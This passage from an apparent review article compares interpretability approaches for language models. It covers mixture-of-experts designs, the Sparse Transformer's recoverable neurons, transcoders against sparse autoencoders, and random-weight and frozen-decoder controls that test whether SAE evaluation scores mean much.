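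They then compared architectures with the same number of active parameters, meaning the parameters a model uses on each token. The table below includes Switch, which is a standard mixture of experts, and two versions of Monet, which has far more experts.

| Model | Validation loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (GELU) | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| GPT-2 with ReLU | 0.215 | 0.312 | 0.581 |
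| SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Monet, horizontal | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Monet, vertical | 0.212 | 0.283 | 0.482 |
| Switch | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

The losses are close, so differences in prediction quality are unlikely to explain the gaps. SoLU, the activation function that Anthropic designed for readable neurons, scores below plain GPT-2 on both measures, as do both versions of Monet. This doesn't refute the earlier SoLU result, which came from people rating neurons on ordinary text. It shows that an advantage on one test may not carry over to another.

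Most of MoE-X's gain in coverage comes from using a mixture of experts, since Switch, which also uses one, scores only 0.004 lower. ReLU experts account for most of the further gain in reconstruction, raising it from 0.734 to 0.829 even with an ordinary router. The new router adds only another 0.011.

MoE-X's large lead in reconstruction depends on starting from a trained model. Yang and colleagues initialized it from a trained dense model because each expert sees only a fraction of the tokens and would otherwise be undertrained. When they gave the dense model the same amount of extra training, it reached 0.377 on coverage and 0.674 on reconstruction. MoE-X trained from scratch reached 0.398 and 0.657.

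In the table, MoE-X's coverage of 0.428 is below the 0.45 of the narrow model with an SAE. Yang and colleagues report that MoE-X beats the SAE at equal total parameters, in a comparison that also varied the number of active experts. But the best SAE results from Karvonen and colleagues, 0.48 for coverage and 0.85 for reconstruction, are above both of MoE-X's scores in the table. Those results come from a separately trained model of similar design, so the small gap in reconstruction means little.

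The SAE was also small, with 4,096 latents compared with MoE-X's 16,384 neurons. OpenAI had trained a far larger SAE on GPT-4 the year before. Coverage uses the best unit for each property, so adding units can raise the score but never lower it. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs with 8,192 latents scored higher than those with 4,096.

The SAE's features also came from the residual stream, while the other scores used neurons inside one MLP. It's hard to say which side this favours. An SAE trained on the wide model or on MoE-X would have given a more direct comparison, but Yang and colleagues don't report one.

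### The language results

For ordinary text, Yang and colleagues trained models on FineWeb, a collection of web pages. They measured how well models predicted text using perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. On OpenWebText, GPT-2 Small had a perplexity of 22.83. Replacing its activations at layer 8 with the SAE's reconstructions raised the perplexity to 31.60, an increase in loss of about 0.33. MoE-X Small had a perplexity of 19.42.

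The increase shows that the SAE misses information that GPT-2 uses. Reading the latents does not cause this increase, because it leaves the model unchanged. Yang and colleagues credit MoE-X with perfect fidelity because its neurons are part of the model, but GPT-2's polysemantic neurons are also part of the model.

A detection score, a version of the yes-or-no AutoInterp test, measured readability on 1,000 randomly chosen units from each model. Llama 3.1 70B wrote and judged the descriptions, using passages from the whole range of activation strengths. MoE-X Small matched the SAE on GPT-2 Small, and MoE-X Medium scored higher.

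The result for MoE-X Medium is weak evidence against SAEs, because the model uses 555 million parameters per token, compared with 124 million for GPT-2 Small. Yang and colleagues didn't test an SAE on GPT-2 Medium. MoE-X Small is closer in size to GPT-2 Small, but it still uses 180 million parameters per token and stores roughly 520 million. Yang and colleagues also tested only one layer of each model, choosing a middle layer because reconstruction had peaked at layer 6 of 8 in their chess experiments.

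These objections don't undermine MoE-X's gain over GPT-2's own neurons, at least in chess, where the gain holds at nearly equal loss and remains after the dense model is trained further. The language result also suggests that neurons in a model designed for interpretability can be about as easy to describe as latents from one particular SAE. The paper doesn't support the broader claim that MoE-X surpasses SAEs, because it never tests a strong SAE on an ordinary model of comparable size.

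### A more closely matched comparison

*Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) removed several of these mismatches. Each layer of its model, MoWE, has 768 experts, and the router picks 38 of them. Every expert reads the whole input vector but writes to only one of the 768 output coordinates, so experts in the same layer can't write over each other. The team trained MoWE and a dense model on the same 10 billion tokens, with almost equal computation per token. They then trained an SAE with 12,288 latents on the MLP output at every layer of both models, and scored both the coordinates and the latents there.

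A judge model described each unit from 20 passages on which it was strongly active, then rated how well the description fitted 20 others. To penalise vague descriptions, the team also had the judge rate a description borrowed from another unit. If the correct description scores $r$ and the borrowed one $q$, then

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{r-q}{1-q}.$$

The correction puts MoWE ahead of a standard mixture of experts. The standard model's output coordinates had a higher $r$ than MoWE's (0.630 against 0.601), but borrowed descriptions also fitted them much better than they fitted MoWE's (0.495 against 0.162).

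The specificity of MoWE's own coordinates was 0.523, compared with 0.489 for SAE latents from the dense model. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was −0.002 to 0.070, so the difference isn't statistically clear. The dense model's raw coordinates scored 0.375, and those of the standard mixture of experts scored 0.268. MoWE's SAE scored highest, at 0.556, and its difference from the dense model's SAE was statistically clear.

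This is better evidence than the MoE-X results for a near tie in readability, and it suggests the two approaches can be combined. However, Mankash and colleagues scored only one trained model of each type, using only strong activations. The SAE also has 16 times as many units as there are coordinates, which may let it separate finer concepts.

MoWE had a slightly lower loss than the dense model (2.417 against 2.452), but it has 274 million parameters to the dense model's 104 million. The standard mixture of experts reached a loss of 2.22 with 3.3% more computation per token and a third more parameters than MoWE. Giving each expert its own output coordinate therefore appears to worsen performance considerably.

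### Monet

Monet tries to make each expert narrow enough to represent one concept. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, gave every layer 262,144 experts without storing them all separately. In the horizontal version, an expert consists of one of 512 input halves and one of 512 output halves:

$$E_{ij}(x) = V_j\,\sigma(U_i x + b_i) + c_j.$$

The $512 \times 512$ pairs give 262,144 experts, but the number of stored parameters grows only with the square root of the number of experts. The vertical version splits each expert into left and right halves instead.

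The vertical version, the better of the two, came close to ordinary LLaMA models of similar size. At about 4 billion parameters, it averaged 0.511 on eight benchmarks, compared with 0.520 for LLaMA. Park and colleagues show experts that respond to US states, chemical compounds or Bayesian statistics. In a version trained on code, removing the experts associated with Python lowered the success rate on Python problems by 30.6 percentage points and the rate on problems in five other languages by an average of 1.1 points.

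Park and colleagues also compared Monet with SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Replacing the MLP outputs with SAE reconstructions lowered Gemma's benchmark average from 0.571 to 0.473. When the team also suppressed latents for one subject at a time, accuracy on business questions fell by about 8 to 10 points whichever of the 14 subjects they targeted. The drop hardly depended on the target, so it probably came from the reconstruction error. The test therefore provides little evidence about how precisely suppressing latents can remove knowledge.

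Monet's claims are harder to reconcile with its low chess scores. Yang and colleagues suggest that Monet's experts can't work independently because they share parts of their routing. The discrepancy may also arise because Park and colleagues interpret whole experts by their routing scores, while the chess test uses the activations inside the experts.

### Describing experts in ordinary models

Standard mixtures of experts may already have some of the readability that these designs aim for. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested 12 models by training classifiers to detect 58 concepts from a few neurons. In mixtures of experts, a single neuron was often nearly enough to detect a concept. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, did better than the dense OLMo-7B. The advantage was larger in models that activate a smaller share of their experts, and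 *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) reports the same pattern in toy models.

Part of this advantage may come from how Herbst and colleagues measured it. For each concept, they picked the best expert in any layer, which gives a mixture of experts many more candidates than a dense model. They also tested each expert only on the tokens that the router had sent to it, so the router had already done some of the sorting.

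Without training an SAE, they then had a language model describe each expert as a whole in one sentence, based on the 20 passages where the expert added most to the residual stream. Most of these descriptions had F1 scores above 0.8 in a yes-or-no test. One expert closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language.

To check that the descriptions reflect what experts contribute to the output, the team wrote new sentences based on the descriptions of 30 experts in OLMoE. In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the expected word. In 80% of cases, the router did not select the expert on sentences written for other experts. This supports the descriptions, but the team measured each expert's direct contribution and did not remove the expert to see what changed.

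A one-sentence description can also leave out much of what an expert does. In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with about a million latents on the outputs of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts per layer. Each layer's output is a weighted sum of its experts' outputs, so they could divide each latent's input exactly among the experts. In each layer, over half of the latents had a single expert that accounted for at least 20% of the positive contributions.

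In layer 30, the average expert was a major contributor to more than 9,000 latents. In a sample of these latents for one expert, 87% concerned Java programming. Another expert combined algorithms with exercise and health. Zhuo and colleagues could barely detect this mixture from the tokens sent to the expert but found it easily from the latents.

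## Recovering known neurons in the Sparse Transformer

A latent can have a clear description without matching anything the model computes with. Researchers can't directly check for a match in an ordinary model because nobody knows the right decomposition in advance. Korznikov and colleagues built the Sparse Transformer to avoid this problem. Its MLP neurons are interpretable and only a few are active at a time, so an SAE trained on one of its layers should recover them.

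### The cost of sparse neurons

The Sparse Transformer has five layers and a residual stream of 256 numbers. It learned from TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories generated by GPT-4. Each MLP computes

$$\text{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\,\text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\,x)\big),$$

which is almost the formula of a TopK SAE, built into the model itself. A neuron's row of $V_{\text{in}}$ is called its key, and its column of $V_{\text{out}}$ is called its value. With $K = 8$, the output is a weighted sum of eight values.

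The team trained 35 models, with $256M$ neurons per MLP for $M$ from 1 to 64. At each width, they tried four values of $K$ from 8 to 64, plus a dense version with no limit. They fitted the final loss with

$$L(M, K) = 1.696 \cdot M^{-0.038} \cdot K^{-0.015}.$$

For the main model, with $M = 32$ and $K = 8$, the formula predicts a loss of $1.696 \times 0.877 \times 0.969 \approx 1.44$. The measured loss was 1.466, about 0.025 higher. That error is two-thirds of the reduction in loss the formula predicts from doubling the width, so the formula describes the trend better than it ranks neighbouring settings.

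According to the formula, cutting $K$ from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and an MLP 2.3 times as wide makes up for it. The main Sparse Transformer needs eight times as many neurons as the dense model with the same loss, which has $M = 4$. It also has to compute all 8,192 activations before keeping the largest eight, although a mixture of experts could reduce this computation. Wider MLPs also have more dead neurons, with 22.9% dead at $M = 64$ and $K = 8$, compared with 3.5% in the main model.

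### Readable neurons and small circuits

Sparsity made the neurons much easier to describe:

| Model | AutoInterp score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, $M = 1$ | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, $M = 4$ (same loss) | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, $M = 32$ (same width) | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse Transformer | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

Width explains little of the gain, because the dense model of the same width is still 0.2 behind. The team also inspected 20 random neurons from the Sparse Transformer by hand and found a specific pattern for each. One responds to planning verbs, another to the moral at the end of a story, and a third to loud noises.

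Some of the gap may come from the scoring. TopK removes weak activations, which are often the hardest to describe, while the dense neurons kept theirs. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) kept only the ten strongest neurons on each token in a layer of Gemma 2 2B, which raised the neurons' score from 0.710 to 0.772 without retraining. Korznikov and colleagues did not try the same cut-off on their dense models, but a rise of that size would still leave most of the gap.

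The Sparse Transformer also has small circuits. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. Eleven MLP neurons preserve over 95% of this probability when all the others are set to zero. Some respond to the words "for", "something" and "to", one responds to a character's hunger, and later ones promote verbs. Removing the 11 neurons cuts the probability to a fifth, while removing 11 random neurons hardly changes it.

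Fifteen of the 16 prompts tested had a circuit of at most 50 neurons that reached a faithfulness of 0.95. The median circuit had 12 neurons. Faithful circuits were not always complete. For a prompt ending in "mirror", three neurons preserved 96% of the probability, but removing them still left 90% of the probability, so other neurons must support the same prediction.

All 16 prompts have an easy answer, to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.8. The counts leave out the attention heads, which stay intact. The design also limits circuit size, since at most 40 MLP neurons can be active on a token across the five layers.

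Korznikov and colleagues did not extract circuits from their dense models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports near-perfect faithfulness on subject–verb agreement with about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary and far larger model. The two figures differ in the expected direction, but the models, the tasks and the way of silencing the other neurons also differ. The weight-sparse study has a closer comparison between sparse and dense circuits.

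### Matching latents to true neurons

For the recovery test, Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on the Sparse Transformer's middle MLP. They gave each method the correct settings, 8,192 latents with 8 active at a time, which nobody would know for an ordinary model. Both had to reproduce the MLP's output. For each true vector $u_i$, the team found the learned vector $r_j$ with the most similar direction and averaged the results:

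$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \cos(u_i, r_j).$$

A score of 1 means perfect recovery. The SAE's decoder scored 0.465 against the neurons' values, and the transcoder's output vectors scored 0.709. The transcoder's input vectors scored 0.564 against the neurons' keys.

Chance is well above zero here, because each neuron gets the best match out of 8,192. The cosine between two random directions in 256 dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{256} = 1/16$. The largest of 8,192 such cosines is usually about 3.8 standard deviations above zero, or

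$$3.8 \times \tfrac{1}{16} \approx 0.24.$$

The transcoder scores about 0.47 above chance and the SAE about 0.23, so the transcoder's lead is proportionally larger than in the raw scores. On a scale from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect recovery, they score about 0.62 and 0.30.

Real neuron vectors may not spread evenly over all 256 dimensions, which would raise the chance level. If they mostly lay within 64 dimensions, random directions from the same space would score about 0.45, close to the SAE's result. A control using random directions with the same spread as the real vectors would settle this. The average also doesn't show how recovery varies between neurons. A score of 0.709 could mean that most neurons have a fair match, or that about 60% have a perfect match and the rest are at chance.

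The SAE's low score is surprising because this layer fits its assumptions exactly. Every output is a sum of eight vectors from a fixed set of 8,192. But the SAE reconstructed the outputs with a normalized error of only 0.038 using a different set of directions. Accurate reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that latents are the model's own parts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) also found this on synthetic data.

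One likely reason is that the SAE receives only the sum of the active values, while the transcoder receives the input that determines which neurons fire. The SAE's one-step encoder may also limit it. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that such an encoder cannot recover every sparse combination when there are more features than dimensions.

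Replacing the encoder after training may not be enough, though. In tests with known features, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports that switching to a slower search did not make up for flaws in an SAE's learned directions, but a method that used the slower search while learning its directions did better. A stronger post-hoc method might therefore recover more of the Sparse Transformer's neurons than this SAE did.

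The transcoder had its own advantage because it has nearly the same form as the MLP it imitates. Copying the MLP's weights would have given it zero error, though it did not find this solution. To test the effect of this similarity, Korznikov and colleagues changed the number of active latents and the rule for choosing them, which made an exact copy impossible. The transcoder still scored higher every time, for example 0.661 to 0.378 with four active latents. These variants still closely resemble the MLP, so the lead could be smaller on a different kind of layer.

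### Transcoders and SAEs on larger models

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, compared the two methods on ordinary models with up to about 2 billion parameters. They also introduced the skip transcoder, which adds a linear map of the input:

$$f(x) = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2.$$

The linear part of the MLP's computation can then go through $W_{\text{skip}}$, so the latents can capture the rest. The table shows results with 32 active latents. Detection is again the yes-or-no test, and the loss increase is how much the loss rises when the model runs on the reconstructions.

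| Model | Detection, SAE | Detection, skip transcoder | Loss increase, SAE | Loss increase, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 70.2% | 80.9% | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Pythia 410M | 72.7% | 83.8% | 0.49% | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.7% | 79.4% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 75.8% | 79.6% | 1.60% | 0.53% |

On Pythia 160M, a transcoder without the skip term scored 78.7% on detection but raised the loss by 1.23%, slightly more than the SAE did. Most of the gain in readability therefore comes from changing the training target, while the lower loss depends on the skip term. That term is a dense matrix with no readable units, so it makes the imitation more accurate but its contribution is hard to interpret. Neither method was consistently better on absorption or on sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents can identify a labelled concept.

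The SAEs for Gemma 2 2B also seem to have been weak. They explained only 17–22% of the variance in the four layers tested, while a publicly released SAE that Ye and colleagues tested on a middle layer of the same model explained 70%. With that SAE, the gap in AutoInterp nearly disappeared. The SAE scored 0.782 and a transcoder scored 0.790.

Studies also disagree about which method preserves the model's predictions better. Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders did as well as or better than SAEs on GPT-2 Small and two Pythia models. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which released the SAE and transcoder that Ye and colleagues used, reports that transcoders did worse on Gemma 2 2B. One possible reason is that each neuron in Gemma's gated MLPs multiplies two signals, which may be harder for a standard transcoder to imitate.

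None of these tests has a known answer, but researchers can compare a transcoder's latents with the neurons of the MLP it imitates. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) did this for 13 transcoders on models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They counted a latent as a "neuron feature" if its input and output directions both closely matched those of one neuron, usually with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. In late layers of the Gemma 3 models, these latents accounted for 58–83% of all latent activity.

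The other latents were less stable. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting point. When each transcoder had about a million latents, only about 22,000 latents in the first had a close match in the second, and nearly half of these were neuron features.

Ye and colleagues found much less overlap in their Gemma model. Only 5.7% of neurons had a transcoder latent with a cosine similarity above 0.9, and 41% had none above 0.3. However, they used a stricter threshold, a middle layer and a transcoder with only 16,384 latents.

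Matching a neuron means less in an ordinary model than in the Sparse Transformer, since the neuron may be polysemantic. A latent without a match may be an artefact, or it may be a feature spread over several neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski give a possible example of such a feature from Gemma 3 4B. When the model translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons were active, but each also responded to other things, such as different colours or words that sound like "red". Some transcoder latents combined a few neurons and were most active only on "red".

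### Compressing a sparse layer into a dense one

If ordinary neurons are polysemantic because a narrow layer has to compute what a much wider sparse one could, compressing the Sparse Transformer should also produce polysemantic neurons. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer of 8,192. It reached a normalized error of 0.078.

To find which dense neurons corresponded to each sparse neuron, the team averaged every dense neuron's activity over the tokens on which the sparse neuron was active. For each sparse neuron, about 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of this activity. Conversely, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of the activity that accompanied each dense neuron. These figures are consistent with the eightfold compression from sparse to dense neurons, since $20 \times 8 = 160$. One dense neuron combined body parts after "own",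 verbs after "they", "again" or "in" after "together", and expressions of time after "upon".

The figure of 150 may be too high, because it is based on which neurons are active together. A dense neuron that fires often will fire alongside many sparse neurons that it does not represent. The weights provide more direct evidence. For each dense neuron, the team averaged the vectors of its associated sparse neurons, counting the more strongly associated ones more heavily. This average typically had a cosine similarity of 0.60 with the dense neuron's own vector, compared with 0.15 in a shuffled control.

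This experiment supports the idea that compression can produce polysemantic neurons, but it doesn't show that ordinary models are compressed versions of sparse ones, because the dense MLP learned from a sparse layer and an ordinary model learns directly from text. The published recovery test used the sparse layer itself. A natural next step would be to train an SAE or a transcoder on the dense MLP and check whether it recovers the original sparse neurons. That would test post-hoc recovery under the conditions researchers designed it for.

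Shabalin and Piotrowski tried compression on a layer from an ordinary model. They trained new MLPs of the same design, at four widths, to imitate a 10,240-neuron MLP from Gemma 3 4B. They counted an original neuron as recovered if a new neuron matched it with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

| Neurons in the new MLP | Original neurons recovered |
|---|---|
| 10,240 | 72.6% |
| 5,120 | 28.2% |
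| 2,560 | 6.3% |
| 1,280 | 0.9% |

The unexplained variance rose only from 2.3% at the largest width to 15.2% at the smallest, so the narrow MLPs imitated the layer fairly well even though they lost almost all of its individual neurons. In one narrow MLP, several punctuation neurons together reproduced part of the effect of a missing neuron for opening parentheses. Even the full-width MLP missed more than a quarter of the neurons, although it could have copied the layer exactly. A transcoder may therefore fail to find a neuron because training is difficult, not because of anything about the neuron.

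### The missing comparison with a dense model

The AutoInterp results compare the Sparse Transformer's neurons with ordinary neurons. Comparing designing a readable model with decomposing an ordinary one would also require scores for SAE latents on the loss-matched dense model, which Korznikov and colleagues do not report in the paper or its appendices.

The tests by Ye and colleagues are the nearest substitute. SAE latents scored 0.07 higher than raw neurons in both Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. If an SAE added the same amount to the dense model's 0.605, the Sparse Transformer would still score much higher. But the gain could easily be bigger, because the dense neurons in the Sparse Transformer study start from a lower score. The gap between latents and neurons was also much wider in Anthropic's blind ratings of a one-layer model.

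The Sparse Transformer seems to do better in human ratings, but these are no easier to compare. One of Ye's co-authors examined 50 SAE latents from Gemma 2 2B without knowing where they came from and could interpret only 15. Korznikov and colleagues found a pattern in all 20 neurons they sampled, but they knew which model they were inspecting. Children's stories also cover fewer subjects in simpler language than web pages, which probably makes any neuron easier to describe.

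It is also unclear whether the design would work as well on ordinary text. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that a model this small, trained on stories, cannot show how abstract reasoning or world knowledge would appear in sparse neurons. In *TopK Language Models* (2025), Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues trained a related design on about 20 billion tokens of educational web pages. It keeps 64 values active in each layer's output, except in the last two layers, which stay dense.

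The values in this model responded to narrower sets of tokens than those in an ordinary model, but the model was considerably worse at predicting text. With 24 layers and 2,048 values per layer, the sparse model had a perplexity of 11.63, compared with 9.33 for the dense version. A dense model with only eight layers did better, at 11.22. Takahashi and colleagues describe the losses on other benchmarks as small, but accuracy on a set of easy science questions fell from 64% to 33%. Their limit applies to the residual stream, so it probably harms performance more than a limit on MLP neurons alone would.

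## Random controls for sparse autoencoder scores

An SAE trained on an ordinary model has no known neurons to match, so researchers judge it by its scores on reconstruction, readability and a few standard tasks. High scores are good evidence that an SAE found the model's own features only if an SAE that missed them would score much lower. Several groups have tested this with SAEs that had little or no chance of finding those features, and some scores were almost as high.

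### A synthetic test with 3,200 known features

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, which shares its first author with the Sparse Transformer study, begins with artificial data. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions $f_i$ in 100 dimensions and built each activation as

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\,c_i\,f_i,$$

where $b_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is its strength, usually close to 1. About 20 features were present at a time. The team gave every SAE the right settings, 3,200 latents with 20 active, and compared TopK with three newer types. BatchTopK applies the budget to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each latent. Matryoshka SAEs contain smaller SAEs nested inside them, each of which has to reconstruct the activation without the rest.

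When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types recovered almost none, though they explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for 3 of the 3,200 features.

In a more realistic version, the most common features were present in about 6% of samples and the rarest in about three in a million. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common, so these percentages understate how much of the feature activity they cover. The most common 8% of features account for roughly 55% of all activity, and the most common 43% for almost 99%. Rare features may still be the ones an investigator cares about, and this caveat doesn't apply to the version in which all features were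 equally frequent.

The test is more crowded than a real model. It has one active feature for every five dimensions, while the SAEs that the team trained on Gemma 2 2B had about one active latent for every 14. An encoder that compared each activation with all the true directions would typically find around 50 absent features that looked as strong as a present one. But TopK succeeded on the same data, so the other three types failed to use information that was there. TopK also did best on a separate synthetic benchmark with correlated features. Its mean best cosine was 0.64 with 20 active latents, compared with 0.31–0.44 for the others.

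### Freezing parts of an SAE at random values

Korznikov and colleagues then trained ordinary SAEs with 73,728 latents on real activations from the middle of Gemma 2 2B, alongside three controls. The *frozen decoder* keeps each latent's output direction at its random starting value, so only the encoder is trained. The *soft-frozen decoder* lets each direction move but keeps its cosine similarity with the starting direction at 0.8 or more. The *frozen encoder* fixes the random directions that determine when latents respond, so only the thresholds and the decoder are trained.

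The controls' headline scores were close to those of fully trained SAEs. On AutoInterp, the controls scored 0.87 and the fully trained SAEs 0.90. On sparse probing, which here uses the single best latent for each concept, the controls scored 0.69 and the fully trained SAEs 0.72. On RAVEL, an editing test, the controls scored 0.73 and the fully trained SAEs 0.72. RAVEL might, for example, replace some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". After a good edit, the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The RAVEL score averages the success rates for changing the target fact and for preserving the others.

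These figures combine the best results from different controls. The 0.69 on probing comes from a frozen decoder that scored only 0.55 on editing. The 0.73 on editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which scored 0.66 on probing.

The soft-frozen decoder is also a weak control, because its directions can learn a great deal. A direction $d$ at the limit has the form

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u,$$

where $r$ is the random start and $u$ is any perpendicular direction that training selects. The squares of the two coefficients add up to 1, so a latent that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still have a cosine of about 0.6 with a real feature. By chance alone, the best of 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would reach only about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within the allowed range of any latent.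 That rules out a close match, but a partial match may be enough to make an edit work.

The paper's own results for tighter limits support this objection. The table shows BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active latents. The values in the second column follow from the limit on the cosine.

| Minimum cosine with start | Largest learned component | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
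| No limit (fully trained) | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

The editing score falls only slightly until the last row, where the directions are fixed during training and the score drops sharply. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, since it would change no target facts and preserve all the others. The fully trained SAE scores 0.22 above this baseline and the frozen decoder 0.06 above it. The frozen encoder scores 0.64, better than the frozen decoder but still well below the trained SAE.

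The same floor explains some of the ties elsewhere. At a later layer of Gemma and in Llama 3 8B, even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51–0.53 on editing. One Llama control explained none of the variance and scored at chance on probing, yet still scored 0.485 on editing. Ties on editing in those layers therefore provide almost no evidence about the features.

In probing, by contrast, random directions achieve most of what a trained SAE achieves, and letting them change somewhat during training doesn't help. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, there will be some that track almost any given concept by chance. The gap is somewhat wider when the probe can use five latents, with the best frozen decoder scoring 0.80 and the trained SAE 0.85.

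The AutoInterp result is less damaging than it first appears. AutoInterp scores measure only how well an explanation predicts when a latent is active. That depends on the encoder, which both decoder controls still train. With the encoder frozen, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. A good score therefore suggests that the encoder learned something, but it doesn't show that the model uses the latent's output direction.

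Korznikov and colleagues also ran significance tests across three layers, two SAE types and five versions of the controls. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each SAE had only three training runs, so some of the other comparisons may have been too noisy to show a difference. The researchers present the study as a criticism of how SAEs are evaluated, not as a judgment on SAEs themselves.

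### SAEs on untrained transformers

Another control is to train the SAE as usual, but on a language model with randomized weights. Anthropic did this in 2023 with a one-layer transformer, and the SAE trained on a copy with shuffled weights was clearly worse. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the original models, on copies with random weights that matched the originals in average size and spread, and on the models as they were before training. For each SAE, they scored 100 latents with a version of AutoInterp in which the judge decides whether the right tokens have been highlighted.

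In the smallest models, latents from the trained version scored higher than those from the random version, but in the largest, the two sets of scores overlapped across the layers. An SAE can still fail the test. When Heap and colleagues gave a trained model a new random vector for every token, even when a word repeated, the scores fell almost to chance.

That contrast suggests that SAEs can score well on random networks by learning latents for individual words. A random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, and most words are rare, so such latents are easy to learn. "Active on the word 'river'" is then a correct description of a latent and earns a high score, although the network has learned nothing about rivers. Heap and colleagues checked how many different tokens each latent responded to. In random models, latents tended to respond to one or a few tokens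 at every depth. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected if those layers represent more abstract things.

Random weights do much more harm when the features depend on computation, as in the chess tests, where no single move gives the positions of all the pieces. The result from Heap and colleagues means that an average AutoInterp score can't show how much more SAEs learn from trained models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained models.

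### Different seeds, different latents

If a model has one true set of features and SAEs find it, two SAEs trained on the same activations should learn the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their starting weights. They matched the latents of the two SAEs one to one, once by encoder directions and once by decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

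SAEs trained with different seeds shared 42% of their latents on an MLP in Pythia 160M (32,768 latents per SAE) and 30% on Llama 3 8B (131,072 latents per SAE). The proportion of latents unique to one SAE fell only slowly as more seeds were added. With nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of an average SAE's latents still appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the unshared latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. Its partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to something else. A single SAE therefore misses features that another run would have found, even when both have good scores.

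Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared. In a typical SAE with 16,384 latents, 52% of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and 10% reappeared in at most 5%. This is more agreement than Paulo and Belrose found, probably in part because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions and used smaller SAEs. Longer training reduced the share of unstable latents, but the share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

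Removing the unstable latents raised the model's loss far less than removing stable ones, even when the team removed four times as many unstable latents to make up for their lower activity. The unstable latents were also more superficial. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents. One example was "the substring 'Tro' at the start of words".

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable latents are different descriptions of the same thing. If several features lie in one plane, many sets of directions in that plane will rebuild the activations about equally well, and the seed determines which set the SAE learns. In a synthetic test with 20 features in a shared plane and 80 spread over all 32 dimensions, the 80 reappeared almost every time and the 20 only about a quarter of the time.

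In GPT-2, the space containing one SAE's unstable latents also captured most of the unstable latents from other runs. But that space is large. By the team's measure, its effective size is more than 450 dimensions, about 60% of GPT-2's 768. The overlap is some evidence that unstable latents aren't just noise, though it doesn't show what any one of them means.

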